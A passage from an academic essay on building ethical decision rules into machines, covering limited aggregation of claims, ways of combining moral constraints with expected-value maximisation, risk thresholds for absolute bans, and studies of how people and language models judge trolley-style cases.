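| One death or a billion mild impairments | 85 against 0 | The death |
| Ten severe impairments or 100 mild ones | 90 against 100 | The mild impairments |

These results depend heavily on the threshold. If the designer raises it from 0.10 to 0.11, severe impairments become irrelevant to death, and even a billion of them no longer outweigh one death, although ten did before. Keeping the threshold at 0.10 and raising the strength of a death from 85 to 91 has the same effect. Nobody can measure the badness of an impairment this precisely, which is one reason critics call such tests vague.

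Alec Walen has proposed that a claim's weight should shrink gradually as the competing claim gets stronger, reaching zero at the threshold. This removes the sudden jump, but a small error in the threshold still makes an enormous difference. Suppose the weight falls in a straight line, from full weight against an equal claim to zero against a claim ten times as strong (a threshold of 0.1). It would then take more than 1,445 severe impairments to outweigh a death. With a threshold of 0.105, it would take about 9,600, and above 0.106 no number would be enough.

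Some philosophers, including John Broome and Michael Huemer, distrust the intuitions behind any such threshold. We can't imagine a billion headaches, so our feeling that they matter less than one death may be worthless. *The Relevance View* (Mann 2026), a summary of a doctoral thesis, rejects this objection. The objection has some force against *Risky Electricity*, where simple addition fails only if the power cut affects a very large number of people, but it has less force where the numbers are small. On the figures above, simple addition would mean letting a patient die to prevent 86 mild impairments, and we can imagine 86 people.

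### Going round in a circle

The three verdicts in the table form a cycle. The machine would prevent ten severe impairments rather than one death, and 100 mild impairments rather than the ten severe ones, but it would prevent the death rather than the 100 mild impairments. If all three options are available and the machine compares two of them, then compares the winner with the third, the option it considers last will win.

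Voorhoeve avoids this by comparing each claim with the strongest competing claim across all the options. The death then makes the mild impairments irrelevant, and the machine prevents the ten severe impairments, by 90 to 85.

But this means an option the machine rejects can affect its choice between the other two. It would have prevented the 100 mild impairments if the dying patient weren't there, but when she is, it prevents the severe ones and still lets her die. Voorhoeve replies that her presence changes what the other options are, because letting her die to treat mild impairments would be disrespectful to her, while letting her die to treat severe ones would not. In Sen's similar example, a dinner guest who takes the medium slice of cake is rude only when the big slice has gone.

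Tomlin finds replies of this kind convincing and adds that even a utilitarian's pairwise choices can form a cycle. Suppose we can give a prize to one of three candidates. Other people would be happiest if A won, less happy if B won, and least happy if C won, but C would be miserable at losing to A in particular. A utilitarian might then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve's solution fails.

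Cycles are a bigger problem for Temkin than for Voorhoeve. Temkin's principle is about which outcome is better, whereas Voorhoeve's is about whom we ought to save, and it isn't obvious that "ought to be saved instead of" must avoid cycles. If B is better than A, C is better than B, and A is better than C, then no designer can give the three outcomes values of V that match this ranking, because A's value would have to be greater than itself. A consequentialist who limits aggregation in this way therefore has to give up the expected-value formula, at least in its usual form.

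Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, has a different objection to letting one death silence weak claims throughout the whole choice. Applied to the figures used here, her example is:

- Option 1 prevents one death.
- Option 2 prevents 1,000 severe impairments.
- Option 3 prevents 999 severe impairments and a million mild ones.

Option 3 beats each of the others when compared one at a time. But when all three are available, the death makes the mild impairments irrelevant, and option 2 beats option 3 by 9,000 to 8,991. The machine then lets a million people suffer mild impairments to spare one person a severe one, because of a death it won't prevent. This seems clearly wrong. Mann concludes that relevance holds only between pairs of options. The mild impairments don't count against saving the life, but they do count in choosing between options 2 and 3. For cycles, where every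 option loses to another, she proposes a rule that depends on more than which option wins each pair.

Mann also shows that adding a terrible option can change the strength of people's claims. Suppose perfect health is worth 100, a headache lowers it to 99, and death is worth 0. A machine can save one person's life or cure a million headaches, and it also has an option in which everybody dies. If the machine measures claims from the worst that could happen to each person, the people with headaches have claims of 100, because they too could have died. Their claims are now relevant, and curing the headaches wins by 100,000,000 to 99,000,100.

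Designers often include "do nothing" in a machine's list of options, so this could easily happen. Deleting options that are worse for some people and better for nobody would remove the terrible option. But that rule would keep an option in which everyone else died if it were the only one that spared one extra person a headache. Measuring how far each person falls short of their best possible outcome gives the right answer in this case, but Mann argues that no single definition works in every case. The choice of baseline matters as much here as it does for causing and allowing harm.

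### Groups with mixed claims

So far, almost every option has involved only one kind of claim. Real groups are mixed, and Tomlin found that Voorhoeve's fourth step is then ambiguous. The machine could compare each claim with the strongest claim it *competes* with, or with the strongest claim *overall*, including those on its own side. Tomlin calls this the anchoring problem. With the figures used above, the two readings give these results:

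| Group 1 | Group 2 | Strongest competing claim | Strongest claim overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death | 10 severe | 85–90: save group 2 | 85–90: save group 2 |
| 1 death, 10 mild | 10 severe, 10 mild | 95–90: save group 1 | 85–90: save group 2 |
| 1 death, 6 mild | 10 severe, a billion mild | 91–90: save group 1 | 85–90: save group 2 |
| 100 mild | 10 severe | 100–90: save group 1 | 100–90: save group 1 |
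| 100 mild, 1 death | 10 severe | 185–90: save group 1 | 85–90: save group 2 |

The second row adds ten mild impairments to each side. This shouldn't change the verdict, but the verdict reverses if the machine judges relevance by the strongest competing claim. The mild impairments in group 1 count because they compete with severe impairments, while those in group 2 don't count because they compete with a death. In the third row, six mild impairments on one side outweigh a billion on the other. This violates a principle Tomlin calls Equal Consideration for Equal Claims.

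Using the strongest claim overall avoids that problem but goes wrong in the last two rows. Tomlin imagines a lifeboat crew on its way to save 100 people from mild impairments. They hear that someone in the same group is dying, and their ethics adviser tells them to turn around and save ten people from severe impairments instead. Under this rule, the dying person's claim makes the other 100 irrelevant but isn't enough on its own to outweigh the ten. This result is wrong because adding a person who needs help should never make a group less worth saving.

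Tomlin finds problems with two further readings. He fears that every version will violate one principle or the other. He had been ready to accept limited aggregation until he worked through these cases.

Voorhoeve's statement covers only choices in which the claims on each side are either all relevant or all irrelevant, so it doesn't cover these cases. But a machine may face groups that mix the two. In *The Relevance View*, Mann (2020) defends using the strongest competing claim. Her later account of relevance suggests a justification, which is that a mild impairment can be a reason to help group 1 rather than people with severe impairments without being a reason to let someone die. That explains why the two sets of mild claims are treated differently, but it doesn't make the third row much easier to accept.

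Steuwer changes the procedure instead. His rule starts with the strongest claims and balances claims against each other only where they are relevant to one another. A person with a strong claim can also veto counting any claims irrelevant to hers, if counting them would keep her from being saved. In the lifeboat case, counting the 100 mild claims helps the dying person, so she has no reason to veto them and the boat keeps going. In the second and third rows, the rule selects group 2, as it would without the mild claims.

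This rule also has an odd result. If each group in the last row gains one more dying person, the new person in group 2 can veto the mild claims in group 1. That leaves two deaths in group 1 against one death and ten severe impairments in group 2. Group 2 now wins by 175 to 170, even though group 1 was winning before both gained the same claim. This result is easier to defend than turning the lifeboat around, and Steuwer thinks it is right because group 2 now includes someone whom the machine would be leaving to die for the sake of mild impairments.

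Kamm's sore throat case also involves mixed groups. Hart agrees with her that a sore throat shouldn't decide which of two people lives. But suppose that saving one of them would also save a hundred people from losing a hand. Even if lost hands can never outweigh a death, it seems wrong to ignore them and toss a coin. Hart concludes that there are two kinds of relevance, one for outweighing a claim and a less demanding one for breaking a tie, in which case a machine would need a threshold for each.

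### Horton's dilemma

Joe Horton argues that every form of limited aggregation faces a "fatal dilemma". Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, restates the dilemma with four kinds of harm. We can give a death a strength of 8, paraplegia 4, a lost limb 2 and a lost finger 1. A claim counts against another only if the other is at most four times as strong, so lost fingers never count against a death.

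Suppose a hospital can treat only one of two wards. Ward 1 has one dying patient, and Ward 2 has 1,000 patients who will each lose a finger. The hospital chooses Ward 1. Then 100 patients facing paraplegia join Ward 1, and five patients facing the loss of a limb join Ward 2. Some rules start by matching the strongest claim with its relevant competitors. Under these rules, the five limbs outweigh the death by 10 to 8, and the fingers then outweigh the paraplegia by 1,000 to 400. The hospital therefore switches to Ward 2, even though Ward 1 gained more patients, with more serious conditions, than Ward 2 did.

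A rule that avoids this mistake has to save Ward 1. But we can divide the same patients differently. In separate choices, the rule prevents five lost limbs rather than one death, and 1,000 lost fingers rather than 100 cases of paraplegia. Yet if the patients facing lost limbs or fingers share one ward and those facing death or paraplegia share the other, the rule saves the patients facing death or paraplegia.

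Hart thinks the first result would be devastating but can be avoided, and considers the second acceptable. We can't avoid the second because we can also pair the groups the other way, so that the death takes priority over the fingers and the paraplegia over the limbs. Whichever ward the hospital saves, it reverses the verdicts from one of the two pairings.

He thinks it is acceptable because combinations often have a value that their parts lack. A football team can be better than its opponents even if each of its players is worse, and one bookend is worth little without the other. In the hospital case, merging the groups changes which claims compete. His own rule matches each claim with the relevant claim closest to it in strength. The paraplegia cases are then matched with the five limbs, which leaves nothing to outweigh the death, so the hospital saves Ward 1. In Tomlin's example, with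 ten mild impairments on each side, this rule would match the mild impairments with each other and would not change the verdict.

Horton gives another case against accepting the second result. You have two pairs of buttons in front of you. Each button saves a different group, and you may press one in each pair. If your arms are long enough to press two buttons at once, you face one large choice, but if they are slightly too short, you face two separate ones. It would be absurd for the right answer to depend on the length of your arms.

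Hart replies that two choices are separate if neither limits the other. Horton's buttons don't limit each other, so they present two separate choices no matter how far you can reach. The wards differ because saving the five limbs also saves the fingers.

This is a good answer to the puzzle, but it leaves a practical problem for a hospital computer. If all requests draw on the same staff, each choice limits the later ones, and a system that answers requests as they arrive has to decide the first before the rest come in. It might save different people than it would if it collected the requests and decided once an hour.

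Budgets create a related difficulty. Tomlin points out that claims on a health budget seldom compete in Voorhoeve's sense, because the hospital can usually afford to satisfy any two of them, though not all of them. The obvious extension is to compare every claim with the strongest one. Suppose, with invented prices, that a hospital has $1 million. One patient will die without a $1,000 treatment, severe impairments cost $100,000 each to treat, and mild ones cost $10. The hospital saves the dying patient, and her claim then makes all the mild ones irrelevant. With the rest, it treats nine severe impairments, a total of 81, when it could have treated 99,900 mild ones. Ignoring the mild impairments is not a way of respecting her here, since the hospital has already saved her.

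The machine could instead set the dying patient's claim aside after meeting it, and start again with the strongest claim left. Tomlin considers a rule of this kind. It solves the problem when the patient is saved, but it is less clear what to do when she isn't. The machine might refuse her a $500,000 operation in order to treat other people's severe impairments, then spend some of the money on mild ones. It is unclear whether respect for her requires that *enough* relevant claims get the money or that *only* relevant claims do.

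### Many small risks of a grave harm

All the claims so far have been certain, but a machine usually has to work with probabilities. One approach is to multiply each claim's strength by its probability before testing whether the claim is relevant. A one-in-a-hundred risk of death would then have a strength of 0.85.

Suppose a machine can either protect 1,000 people from that risk or spare one person a severe impairment that is otherwise certain. Each claim to protection from the risk is less than a tenth as strong as the claim to be spared the impairment, so the machine discards all 1,000 and prevents the impairment. On average, ten people die. Tomlin reports that Michael Otsuka uses Kamm's principle to explain why we shouldn't add up many people's complaints about a low risk of death when one person faces certain serious harm. Refusing to add them up may be plausible for a handful of tiny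 risks, but it is very hard to accept when about ten deaths are almost certain.

The machine could instead decide relevance by how bad the harm would be if it happened, and use the probabilities only when adding up. The 1,000 risks of death would then all count, with a total of 850 against 9, and the machine would prevent them. But this approach would also stop the machine from doing ordinary things. Every car journey carries some risk of killing a pedestrian, so if a passenger's convenience is never relevant to a death, however improbable, the car could never make a trip for the passenger's convenience.

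| Choice | Multiply by probability before testing relevance | Test relevance by severity, then use probability |
|---|---|---|
| Protect 1,000 people from a 1% risk of death, or one person from a certain severe impairment | Spare the impairment | Prevent the risks |
| Drive a passenger somewhere for a mild benefit, with a one-in-a-million risk of killing a pedestrian | Drive | Stay in the garage |

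Each approach fails badly in one row. The 2024 article touches on this when it contrasts judging a decision *ex post*, by who finally gains and loses, with judging it *ex ante*, by what each person could accept beforehand. It quotes Scanlon's suggestion that nobody has reason to object in advance to a principle if enough people benefit and no one has reason to think themselves more likely to be a victim than a beneficiary. This helps with driving because, with the figures used here, anyone would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death, an expected loss of 0.000085, for a benefit worth 1. But the argument works only when the people who bear the risks also receive the benefits, and a pedestrian who never rides in a car gets only the risk.

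The same problem affects Reviewer 2's power cut. Suppose it would cause ten deaths. If the car has data identifying ten patients who depend on ventilators without batteries, each patient has a claim of 85, and together they outweigh the driver. If its data show only that each of 100,000 residents has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of dying, each resident's claim is 0.0085. A car that multiplies claims by their probability before testing whether they are large enough to count discards them all and saves the driver. The car's decision therefore depends on whether it can identify the patients, even though the expected number of deaths is ten in both cases.

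## Combining a constraint with a procedure that maximises

A relevance check on claims changes what the machine adds up without removing any options. Other tests apply to the options themselves and check whether an option uses harm as a means, causes harm or neglects a special duty. The designer has to decide what happens to an option that fails one of these tests. The machine can remove it before maximising, rank it below every option that passes, or lower its score.

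Let EV(a) be the expected value of act a, as before, and let k(a) be the number of times a breaks the constraint. An act passes the test if k(a) = 0.

| Design | Rule |
|---|---|
| Filter | Among the acts with k(a) = 0, choose the one with the greatest EV(a) |
| Lexical priority | Among the acts with the smallest k(a), choose the one with the greatest EV(a) |
| Penalty | Among all the acts, choose the one with the greatest EV(a) − λ × k(a) |

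λ is the penalty for each violation. If at least one option passes the test, the filter and lexical priority make the same choice.

Researchers have built systems of all three kinds, and *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes several of them. The Ethically Compliant Autonomous System framework maximises reward subject to a moral principle, which acts as a filter. Stojanovski and colleagues design a reward that puts avoiding harm first and doing good second. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues adjust penalties until a learning agent behaves ethically.

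### A finite penalty is an exchange rate

Suppose a machine can save several people by using one person as a means, and the penalty for doing so equals the loss of ten lives, including the life of the person used.

| Lives saved | Score with the penalty | Penalty design | Filter or lexical priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 − 10 = −1 | Forbids | Forbids |
| 11 | 11 − 10 = 1 | Requires | Forbids |
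| 1,000 | 1,000 − 10 = 990 | Requires | Forbids |

The last column assumes that the machine can refuse without breaking the constraint. If the designer raises the penalty to 2,000 lives, the machine refuses in all three cases, but it would still use the person to save 2,001.

A finite penalty for killing suits anyone who thinks the ban on killing should give way when enough is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* entry gives the example of a theory that permits killing an innocent person only to save a thousand or more people. A designer can represent this theory by making a killing a thousand times as bad as letting someone die. Someone who thinks the ban is absolute can't accept any such number.

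A finite penalty can still work as an absolute ban if there is a limit to how much good the machine can do. Suppose the best and worst results open to a ward robot differ in value by at most 500. With a penalty of 501, the robot will never knowingly break the constraint when it could avoid doing so. This guarantee fails if the hospital later gives the robot a job in which results can differ by more than 501.

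### When every option fails

Suppose a care robot has promised to visit three patients at noon, but a blocked corridor keeps it from reaching them all in time. It can visit two of them briefly, or spend the whole time with the third, who is in severe pain. The values are invented, and each broken promise carries a penalty of 10.

| Option | Promises broken | Expected value | Score with the penalty |
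|---|---|---|---|
| Visit two patients briefly | 1 | 2 | −8 |
| Stay with the patient in pain | 2 | 15 | −5 |
| Stay where it is | 3 | 0 | −30 |

The filter removes all three options. If the robot's engineers have programmed it to stop when this happens, it stays where it is and breaks every promise. Under lexical priority, it goes to the two patients, since that breaks the fewest promises. Under the penalty design, it stays with the patient in pain, because the extra 13 units of value outweigh the penalty for one more broken promise.

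These results also depend on how the robot counts violations. If it records only whether it has broken *any* promise, all three options violate the constraint equally. Under both lexical priority and the penalty design, the robot then chooses the option with the highest expected value, so the constraint makes no difference once some violation is unavoidable.

Baum and colleagues propose a filter made of ranked principles. The highest-ranked principle that applies to the situation decides which options the machine may consider. If several principles share the top rank, the machine may consider only options that all of them permit, and there may be no such option. A designer who wants the machine to keep running must therefore choose principles of equal rank that never jointly rule out every option. This is hard to check for a machine that will meet situations nobody listed. Baum and colleagues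 also mention a more permissive version, which keeps any option that at least one of the top principles permits. They leave open what a machine should do in a true moral dilemma, where no option is permissible.

### Morality Chains

Most machines will need more than one constraint. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, propose a format called a Morality Chain, which ranks several norms and combines them into one score. Each norm has four parts:

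- a label for a pattern of behaviour or a type of outcome, such as pushing someone to their death;
- a measure, from 0 to 1, of how far the machine's policy shows that pattern;
- a priority, which no other norm in the chain shares;
- a marker for whether the norm requires the pattern or prohibits it.

A policy's score on a norm, M, equals the measure if the norm requires the pattern, and 1 minus the measure if the norm prohibits it. A policy that pushes someone in 30 per cent of runs therefore scores 0.7 on a norm against pushing.

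The overall score is a weighted average of the scores on k norms, numbered from the highest priority to the lowest:

score = (w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + wₖMₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

The lowest norm has a weight of 1. Each higher weight comes from the weights below it:

wᵢ₋₁ = (wᵢ + wᵢ₊₁ + … + wₖ + 1) / β

Here β, the resolution, is the smallest difference in a norm's score that the designer wants to count. For three norms the formula gives:

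| Resolution β | Top norm | Middle norm | Bottom norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2 + 1 + 1) / 1 = 4 | (1 + 1) / 1 = 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | (20 + 1 + 1) / 0.1 = 220 | (1 + 1) / 0.1 = 20 | 1 |

At a resolution of 1, the top norm outweighs the other two together by 4 to 3, so a policy that always keeps the top norm beats any policy that always breaks it. But a policy that breaks the top norm some of the time can score higher than one that always keeps it. A policy that breaks the top norm in 70 per cent of runs and always keeps the other two scores 4 × 0.3 + 3 = 4.2 before dividing by the total weight. A policy that always keeps the top norm and always breaks the other two scores 4.

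At a resolution of 0.1, the same policies score 220 × 0.3 + 21 = 87 and 220, so the one that keeps the top norm wins. The lower norms can outweigh the top one only if the policies' scores on it differ by less than 21/220, or about 0.095. A Morality Chain is therefore still a system of finite weights. It gives the same result as lexical priority when scores on the higher norm differ by at least β, because no norm's score exceeds 1.

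Rosen and colleagues illustrate the method with a trolley that will kill five people. A robot can do nothing, flip a switch so that the trolley kills three others, or push one bystander in front of it. One norm prohibits harming someone by a personal act such as pushing, and the other prohibits deaths, measured as a share of five. At a resolution of 0.01 the higher norm weighs 200 and the lower one 1, which gives these scores:

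| Option | Deaths | Personal harm ranked first | Deaths ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Reversing the ranking changes the best option from flipping the switch to pushing. But when personal harm is ranked first, letting five people die scores only 0.002 less than the best option. Someone who saw only the overall score might think a robot that did nothing had behaved almost perfectly. Longer chains make this worse, since with six norms at the same resolution, the top norm weighs about 20.8 billion times as much as the bottom one. It is therefore important to report the score on each norm as well, as Rosen and colleagues do.

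They also trained agents in small grid worlds based on trolley problems. The environment rewards an agent for reaching a goal quickly and separately records a moral cost for breaking norms. One agent, which used the penalty design, learned from the reward minus a multiple of the moral cost. Two others learned to maximise reward while keeping the expected moral cost below a limit, which is a kind of filter on policies. The agent with the penalty had the highest score in all 14 reported combinations of chain and scenario.

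This is evidence about how well particular algorithms learn, but it doesn't show that penalties are the right way to represent a ban. The scores are also hard to interpret. In one scenario the penalty agent scored 0.996 and the better of the two constrained agents scored 0.849, but an agent that moved at random scored 0.955. Random movement probably rarely leads to pushing anyone, so the random agent would comply with the top norm by chance.

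If a norm concerns whether an event happens at all, such as a push, the training penalty applies only to the first violation in each run. Once the agent has pushed one person, that norm gives it no reason to avoid pushing another, although a separate norm may depend on how many people are harmed.

Rosen and colleagues accept that a strict ranking can't represent dilemmas between norms of equal force. Some of the same researchers have since given these rankings to language models (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *CORDA*).

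### Planning with several moral theories

In Kolker and colleagues' framework, a planner uses several moral theories, such as utilitarianism and an absolute ban on stealing. The people who must approve the system rank the theories, and can give two theories the same rank if they have no preference between them or are unsure which is right.

To choose among plans, the framework adapts a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson called hypothetical retrospection, in which the agent imagines looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes. There is an objection to a plan after a particular outcome if some moral theory judges that another plan:

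1. could have led to a better outcome;
2. had better prospects at the time of the decision.

A theory's objection doesn't count if a higher-ranked theory favours the plan that the machine chose.

Kolker and colleagues describe a company that can either make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. There is an objection if the company makes the beauty product, because it gave up the chance to save lives, but not if it researches the drug and fails, because the research had the better prospects.

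The planner then calculates how objectionable each plan π is:

N(π) = Σ over outcomes h of P(h) × (number of objections to π after h)

The planner chooses a plan with the lowest N. A plan with N = 0 faces no objection whatever happens. If no such plan exists, the planner still returns the least objectionable one. Kolker and colleagues contrast this with the Ethically Compliant Autonomous System, which may find no acceptable plan.

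The test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he can get it only by stealing, and she may need it herself. The planner's criteria were Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare and, in some runs, a rule about stealing.

| Ranking | Plan | N |
|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal above Carla | Steal | 0 |
| Carla above Hal | Wait | 0 |
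| Hal, Carla and a ban on stealing equal | Steal | 0.237 |

Under a weaker rule that permits stealing if Hal pays for the insulin, he steals it and leaves as much money as he can, and N is 0.147. Kolker and colleagues present this as an improvement on 0.237, but their results list Carla's welfare at a lower rank in that run, which may explain part of the drop.

The third row shows that, under uncertainty, giving Carla's welfare strict priority means the planner rules out any risk to her, however likely Hal is to die. In a simpler version of the example, waiting gives Hal an 84 per cent chance of dying, while stealing gives each of them a 25 per cent chance. The planner's N of 0 for waiting means only that the highest-ranked theory blocks every objection, so Hal may still have a complaint.

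The framework also handles ordinary goals, with a budget for how much the machine may spend to reach one. Without this limit, an investment system might donate to charity until its owner went bankrupt. The planner discards every plan whose expected cost exceeds the budget, then looks for the least morally objectionable plan among the rest. If the budget rules out every morally acceptable plan, the machine will still carry out the least objectionable one that remains.

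The method is also slow for large problems, because the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the length of a plan. Kolker and colleagues recommend it for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### How much risk a ban allows

Filtering out options that break a constraint requires knowing which ones do, and often a machine can only estimate this. In Baum and colleagues' hospital example, one principle requires the robot to answer every urgent call, but the robot doesn't know which calls are urgent. They conclude that it can't filter first and maximise afterwards. Instead, it should weight the principles that would apply in each possible situation by how likely the situation is and how highly each principle ranks. If the weights are finite, enough low-ranking principles can outweigh a high-ranking one. If they are infinite, even the slightest chance that a principle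 applies can determine the robot's choice.

An absolute ban on killing faces the same choice. It can't sensibly forbid every act with some chance of killing an innocent person, since that would rule out driving a friend to the airport. If it forbade only acts that were certain to kill, it would hardly ever apply. The natural solution is a threshold, such as permitting an act only if its chance of killing an innocent person is below 0.1 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that any such number is arbitrary.

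It also reports a problem from *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) that doesn't depend on which number we choose. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. You believe you ought to shoot a skier who is trying to kill people, but must never shoot one who doesn't realise what he is doing.

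Suppose you may shoot only if you are at least 95 per cent sure of not killing an innocent person. You are 96 per cent sure that each of two skiers is acting deliberately and so is not innocent, and whether one is innocent is independent of whether the other is. You may then shoot the first skier, and you may shoot the second. But the chance that neither is innocent is 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216, or about 92 per cent, so you may not shoot both.

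A defender of the threshold could say that we should assess each shot separately, but this has an implausible result if one bullet could hit both skiers. Firing that bullet would be a single act with a 92 per cent chance of killing no innocent person, so the threshold would forbid it, even though it would permit shooting the same skiers with two bullets.

### Replies to the skier case

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply that the threshold should apply to each person who might be wronged. Each skier has a 4 per cent chance of being shot while innocent, which is below the 5 per cent limit, so you may shoot both with any number of bullets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two objections to this reply. The first is that the problem returns if one person faces several separate risks. The second, from Michael Huemer, is that the rule permits exposing many people to a risk just below the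 limit but forbids exposing one person to a risk just above it. With a 5 per cent limit, a machine could impose a 4 per cent risk on each of 1,000 people, wronging 40 of them on average, but not a 6 per cent risk on one person.

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, uses a principle called stochastic dominance to try to show that a threshold needn't be arbitrary. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. Nobody should choose a dominated option, because the other option gives them at least as good a chance of reaching whatever level of value they hope for.

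In his example, you have a ticket for a big game this afternoon but may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house. Let p be the probability that you promised.

| | You promised (p) | You didn't promise (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Paint | Keep a promise: +∞ | +5 |
| Go to the game | Break a promise: −∞ | +20 |

The infinities mean only that keeping a promise ranks above every ordinary benefit and breaking one ranks below every ordinary loss. Painting is certain to be worth at least 5, and it is the only option that could be worth +∞. The game could do better only in its chance of being worth at least 20, which is 1 − p, compared with p for painting. Painting therefore dominates if p is at least 1 − p, which means at least 0.5.

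This derivation assumes that keeping a promise is better than never having made one. If keeping a promise were worth only 5, painting would never be worth 20, and the game would be dominated only if you were certain that you had promised. Tarsney says that if the agent is also uncertain about the other values at stake, the argument needs only one of two assumptions: that keeping a promise has positive value, or that breaking one has negative value.

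A threshold of 0.5 is also far too lax for serious constraints. As Tarsney notes, a judge shouldn't ignore the ban on punishing the innocent because the defendant is only 49 per cent likely to be innocent. He treats 0.5 as a minimum standard of caution, to which someone who believes in constraints can add stricter principles. Those principles would need their own justification, so the charge of arbitrariness still applies to the constraints that matter most.

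In the case of the skiers, Tarsney argues that constraints apply to one choice at a time, and that you face two choices even if you fire only one bullet, because you control separately whether each skier dies. You may therefore shoot both. But if the only shot available would kill both skiers, you face a single choice, and shooting is impermissible under the threshold. Gaining the ability to shoot the skiers separately would therefore make it permissible to shoot them together. Tarsney accepts that this is extremely counterintuitive. For a machine, it means the verdict could change when an engineer adds a command the machine never uses.

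Enforcing an absolute ban with infinite penalties doesn't solve the problem. Any chance of a violation gives an option an expected value of −∞, the same as a certain violation. If each option also has some chance of fulfilling an infinitely important duty, its expected value becomes ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Ordinary lexical priority avoids the undefined sums, but it still minimises the probability of a violation no matter how much other value is lost.

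The philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach suggests making lexical priority less extreme by ignoring very small probabilities. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities makes it much harder to decide rationally. Whether a risk is small enough to ignore can also depend on how we divide it up. A 1 per cent chance of killing someone on a ward may seem too big to ignore, but a machine that assesses the ward's ten patients separately might find a 0.1 per cent chance of killing each one and ignore all ten risks.

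Seth Lazar and Lee-Stronach defend a different solution, which keeps expected value but caps the total value of lower-ranked considerations. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Saving any number of lives therefore can't justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person. But a risk of just under 10 per cent can be worth taking to save enough people, since its expected value is just above −100. More serious constraints can carry larger penalties, which reduce the risk that can be justified. A Morality Chain works similarly, because each norm's score has an upper limit and β determines how much risk of violating a higher norm the lower ones can outweigh.

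This reply is the most useful for an engineer because it fits the formula the machine already uses, but it doesn't fully solve the skier problem. Suppose saving n lives is worth 100 × n / (n + 10), which rises towards 100 without reaching it.

| Option | Value of lives saved | Expected cost of killing innocents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot neither skier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shoot one | 100 × 10/20 = 50 | 0.04 × 1,000 = 40 | 10 |
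| Shoot both | 100 × 20/30 ≈ 67 | 0.08 × 1,000 = 80 | −13 |

The machine shoots one skier and lets the other kill ten people, even though the case for shooting each skier is equally strong. Its choice doesn't depend on how many bullets it uses. If every life saved had the same value, two shots that were worthwhile separately would also be worthwhile together. But the total value of saving lives would then have no limit, and saving enough of them would justify a killing that certainly broke the ban. Limiting that value makes the ban absolute, but it also stops the machine from saving the second group.

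The encyclopedia mentions other problems with limiting value in this way, including extreme aversion to risk when the total is close to the upper limit. It also reports a more basic objection to expected value. Some philosophers think that recklessly endangering someone wrongs them even if they happen to escape unharmed, so a lucky escape isn't morally equivalent to an act that was safe all along. If so, we can't work out how good or bad a risky act is just by averaging the values its outcomes would have had if they had been certain.

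### From one act to many machines

A developer who installs a threshold sets a policy for many acts. Suppose a hospital group runs 10,000 robots, each performing one act a day with a 0.05 per cent chance of seriously wronging a patient. A 0.1 per cent threshold permits every act, yet the robots will wrong about five patients a day. If the group instead required a 99.9 per cent chance that no robot ever wronged anyone, it couldn't use them at all.

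The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about criminal courts. Any large court system will almost certainly convict some innocent people, so a rule that caps the risk of *ever* doing so is unworkable. The encyclopedia quotes Hansson's alternative, that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". Hansson's condition would rule out robots that put some patients at risk solely to benefit others, even if every act met the threshold. It doesn't supply a number for the code, but whatever number the hospital chooses should let each patient expect to gain more from the robots' help than she loses from their mistakes.

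## How people and language models judge acts with the same outcome

People ask large language models for moral advice, although nobody has programmed these models to check for harmful means or special duties. Researchers can still find out which features of an act affect a model's answers by using the same method psychologists use to study people. They keep the outcome the same, change one feature, and see whether the answer changes.

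Such experiments can't show which features are morally relevant, because most people could be wrong about that. But the argument from identical outcomes relies on judgments about cases, and it would be weaker if those judgments depended on features that are obviously morally irrelevant.

### What changes people's judgments

Singh and colleagues summarise psychological research showing that people often judge the same outcome differently depending on whether someone caused it by acting or by failing to act, whether the harm was a means to an end, and whether there was physical contact with the victim. They cite, among other studies, *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* by Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006).

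Many philosophers defend the first two distinctions, but it is hard to see why physical contact should matter in itself. Dropping a man through a trapdoor by remote control is no better than pushing him. A feature can therefore strongly affect people's judgments without being a good candidate for a machine's decision rule.

People also care about who dies to save the others. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports votes from *Absurd Trolley Problems*, a web game with millions of players. In the standard case, 73 per cent of 15.3 million votes were for turning the trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. When the one person was the player, only 38 per cent of 13.8 million votes were for turning it. In both cases, turning the trolley kills one person and saves five. The players were not a representative sample, and many were probably joking.

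Ding and colleagues gave the same cases to 14 models widely used in mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Every model turned the trolley in both cases. This doesn't show that the models treat self-sacrifice as required, since someone who thinks it is optional can still choose it, and a model has no life to lose. Many of the paper's other scenarios are confusingly or incompletely described, so these two simple ones are the safest to use.

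### Answering "no" twice

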